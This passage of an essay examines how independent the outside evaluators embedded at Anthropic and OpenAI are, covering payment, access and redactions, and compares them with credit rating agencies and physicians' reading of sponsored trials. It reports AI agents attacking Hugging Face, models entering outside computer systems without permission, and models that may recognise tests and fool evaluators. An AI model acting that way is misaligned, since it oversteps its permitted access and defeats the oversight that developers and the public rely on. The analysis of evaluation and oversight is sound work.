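Payment is the most familiar sign. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company, and that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic will pay for the work directly. It said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. A large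 customer has good reason to want the product safe, but Accenture now has two business relationships with Anthropic that a harsh report could damage.

Other evaluators take no fee. The research nonprofit Transluce is doing a six-week pilot at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and desks but no payment. This removes the financial motive that rating agencies had, but the developer still chooses its evaluators. If a developer dropped an unpaid evaluator, the evaluator would lose the access it needs to do its work. OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff may take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

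Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers with a flat no, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with ties that close would have to decline the audit. These are good reasons to doubt METR's independence, but they don't show which way its reports lean, and several of its 2026 reports were critical of the companies they covered.

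Goodfire's role in the OpenAI program is hard to classify. The company studies the internal workings of AI models, and it will examine OpenAI's training runs mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this resembles contract work and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Treating all four of OpenAI's outside assessors as equally independent would be the same mistake as treating every AAA rating as equivalent.

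### What evaluators see and what they may publish

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Transluce, Goodfire, METR and Apollo Research. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, gives the terms for Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers. A month before OpenAI named the four organizations, Anthropic had announced that six METR employees were working in its offices. The table compares these arrangements with METR's older terms for reviewing an Anthropic risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published that review in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

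| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | What the developer can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | Anthropic's internal version of the report, and nothing else | Any part of the review, or all of it |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, with employee-like access | Some sensitive information, but Anthropic has no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, over four months | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable |
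| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, over six weeks | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

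How much access evaluators have matters because some dangers appear long before a model goes on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behavior behind a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside scrutiny can also help before an evaluator writes anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 records that found three cases of a model entering outside computer systems without permission. The company found a fourth while gathering records to share with METR. A developer's own report can therefore be wrong even when the developer is trying to be candid.

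Redactions are harder for a reader to interpret than payment or access. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined five passages that Anthropic had removed from a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model, and judged that publishing them would have added little to the public's understanding. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the evidence could help other developers speed up. Taking 10 percent off the credibility of every redacted report would be too harsh on the sabotage report and probably too lenient on the November assessment.

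Readers can tell the two cases apart only because METR had the right to state whether redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo and Transluce negotiated similar rights with OpenAI. Investors in 2006 had no such help, because an arranger didn't have to disclose that it had dropped a rating agency.

One gap between a public and a private report is now on record. Anthropic's public report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate if the speedup had been 1.2, just as a AAA rating doesn't show whether a tranche barely qualified. In its *Review of the "Risks from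 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

#### How much a second test is worth

The value of a favorable report depends heavily on the reports a reader doesn't see. Suppose half of all new models are safe enough for a customer's purpose, and an evaluator passes 90 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest.

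| What the customer sees | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| A pass from one evaluator, chosen in advance | 75% |
| A pass from one evaluator, when the developer tried three and published only a favorable result | 60% |
| Passes from two evaluators, with nothing held back | 90% |

OpenAI and Anthropic announced their evaluators before the main results came out, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome report. The figures also assume that evaluators make their mistakes independently. A model that recognizes when it is being tested could fool two evaluators in the same way, so a second pass would add little. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations and says it may be more common than the company believes. A customer who counts two passes as independent makes the same kind of error as a rating agency that assumes defaults on home loans are weakly correlated.

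### Agreeing with a conclusion and faulting its support

Anthropic concluded in its August report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues said their best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

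A customer who read only the word "low" would count this as an endorsement, but its usefulness depends on what the customer is deciding. The risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, and a customer deciding whether to use a July model for the next month can rely on that. The reason will weaken as the models improve, so it can't support signing a three-year contract that includes automatic upgrades. Many buyers of mortgage bonds had the same problem as the customer signing the long contract, since the low losses of 2005 depended on rising house prices.

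The review also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report. These led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In this case the redactions had made the monitoring look better than it was, though Anthropic may still have had legitimate reasons for each of them.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but the published criticism is direct enough to suggest that it didn't use this power to soften the conclusions. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR reports only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments. But we can't see a review that a developer has blocked. A regular series helps because a missing review would leave a gap, and METR's publications list includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

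### How physicians read industry-funded trials

Medicine provides direct evidence that professionals can discount sponsored findings. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, of whom 269 replied. The summaries described trials of high, medium or low rigor. Each named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH, a US government agency), or gave no funding source. The researchers assigned rigor and funding source at random, so differences in the drugs or the physicians can't explain the results.

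| Comparison | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Company funding against no funding statement | Rating of the trial's rigor | 0.63 |
| Company funding against no funding statement | Confidence in the results | 0.71 |
| Company funding against no funding statement | Willingness to prescribe | 0.68 |
| Company funding against NIH funding | Willingness to prescribe | 0.52 |
| Low rigor against medium rigor | Willingness to prescribe | 0.64 |

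An odds ratio below one means lower scores. If half of the physicians would have given an NIH-funded drug at least a certain score, an odds ratio of 0.52 implies that about a third would have given at least that score to the same drug with company funding. Company funding lowered the physicians' scores about as much as a drop from medium to low rigor did.

Physicians in the study also discounted company-funded trials at every level of rigor, including the best trials. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the journal that published the study, objected that readers should judge a trial by its design and data instead of its funder. If the summary already shows how good the design is, the funder should matter less, but it can still matter because a company may choose not to publish its unfavorable trials. Rating shopping creates the same problem.

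The result makes it plausible that readers of AI evaluations would discount a report that the developer paid for, if they noticed. They may miss it, because the terms of an AI evaluation can run to several pages, whereas a funding statement is one short line. The physicians also lost nothing by being suspicious, whereas some readers of AI evaluations have a reason to believe a favorable report, like the insurers who gained from a generous rating. An executive who has already promised a new AI product to customers is one example.

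### Doubting a report and acting on the doubt

Kesselheim and colleagues measured belief and stated intention to prescribe, and the two rose and fell together. But nobody in the study prescribed anything, and the link between belief and action is likely to be weaker in business.

Suppose a customer sees a pass from one evaluator, and the model would earn the customer $1 million if it is safe and cost $2 million if it isn't. A customer who takes the report at face value sees a 75 percent chance that the model is safe and expects to gain $250,000 on average. A customer who suspects that the developer tried three evaluators lowers this chance to 60 percent, expects to lose $200,000, and doesn't buy.

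If the model would earn $3 million when safe, the suspicious customer expects to gain $1 million and buys it anyway. The same can happen when other people bear most of the harm. If the model would earn the original $1 million but the customer would pay only $500,000 of the damage, the customer expects to gain $400,000 at the lower probability. In both cases, a researcher who looked only at sales would conclude that the customer trusted the report.

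The criticisms of OpenAI's program are evidence of doubt, but most came from safety researchers, whose opinions don't necessarily affect what a bank pays for software. Of the four groups of readers, insurers seem the most likely to act on their doubts, because they pay the claims and can adjust premiums slightly. A customer usually has to accept or reject the model, and a regulator may have no legal power to act on a mild suspicion.

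### A study that would measure the discount

Researchers could adapt the physician experiment to the people who make these decisions. Insurance underwriters would be good subjects, because they can answer with a price. Each would receive several invented evaluations of an AI system with the same test results but randomly varied terms, and would quote a premium for a standard policy. The analysis could be:

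ln(premium) = α + β₁ × paid + β₂ × chosen + β₃ × redacted + β₄ × repeated + underwriter

The first four variables record whether the developer paid the evaluator, whether it chose the evaluator, whether it could redact the report, and whether someone else had repeated the test. The last term accounts for underwriters who quote high prices for everything. If β₁ is 0.10, underwriters charge about 11 percent more when the developer pays the evaluator. Because everything else is the same, illiquidity and recession risk can't distort this estimate as they do with bonds.

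If the logarithms of the quotes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the study would need about 430 quotes for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent difference in premiums. It would need only about 60 for a 30 percent difference. Comparing several quotes from the same underwriter would reduce both numbers.

To separate belief from action, the researchers could also ask each participant how likely a serious failure is, and give them a small sum of money to keep or spend on an independent retest. A participant who reports strong doubts but keeps the money has not acted on them. Some versions should vary the quality of the test, to find out whether participants respond more to the funder's name than to weak evidence.

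Testing whether the discounts were justified would be much harder. Bond researchers could compare yields with later losses. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies don't yet make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Rare disasters also provide little data. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year and one with a 0.01 percent chance will probably both cause none that year. Insurance claims for smaller accidents would accumulate faster, but a discount that accurately predicted such claims could still be far too small for the risks that worry METR.
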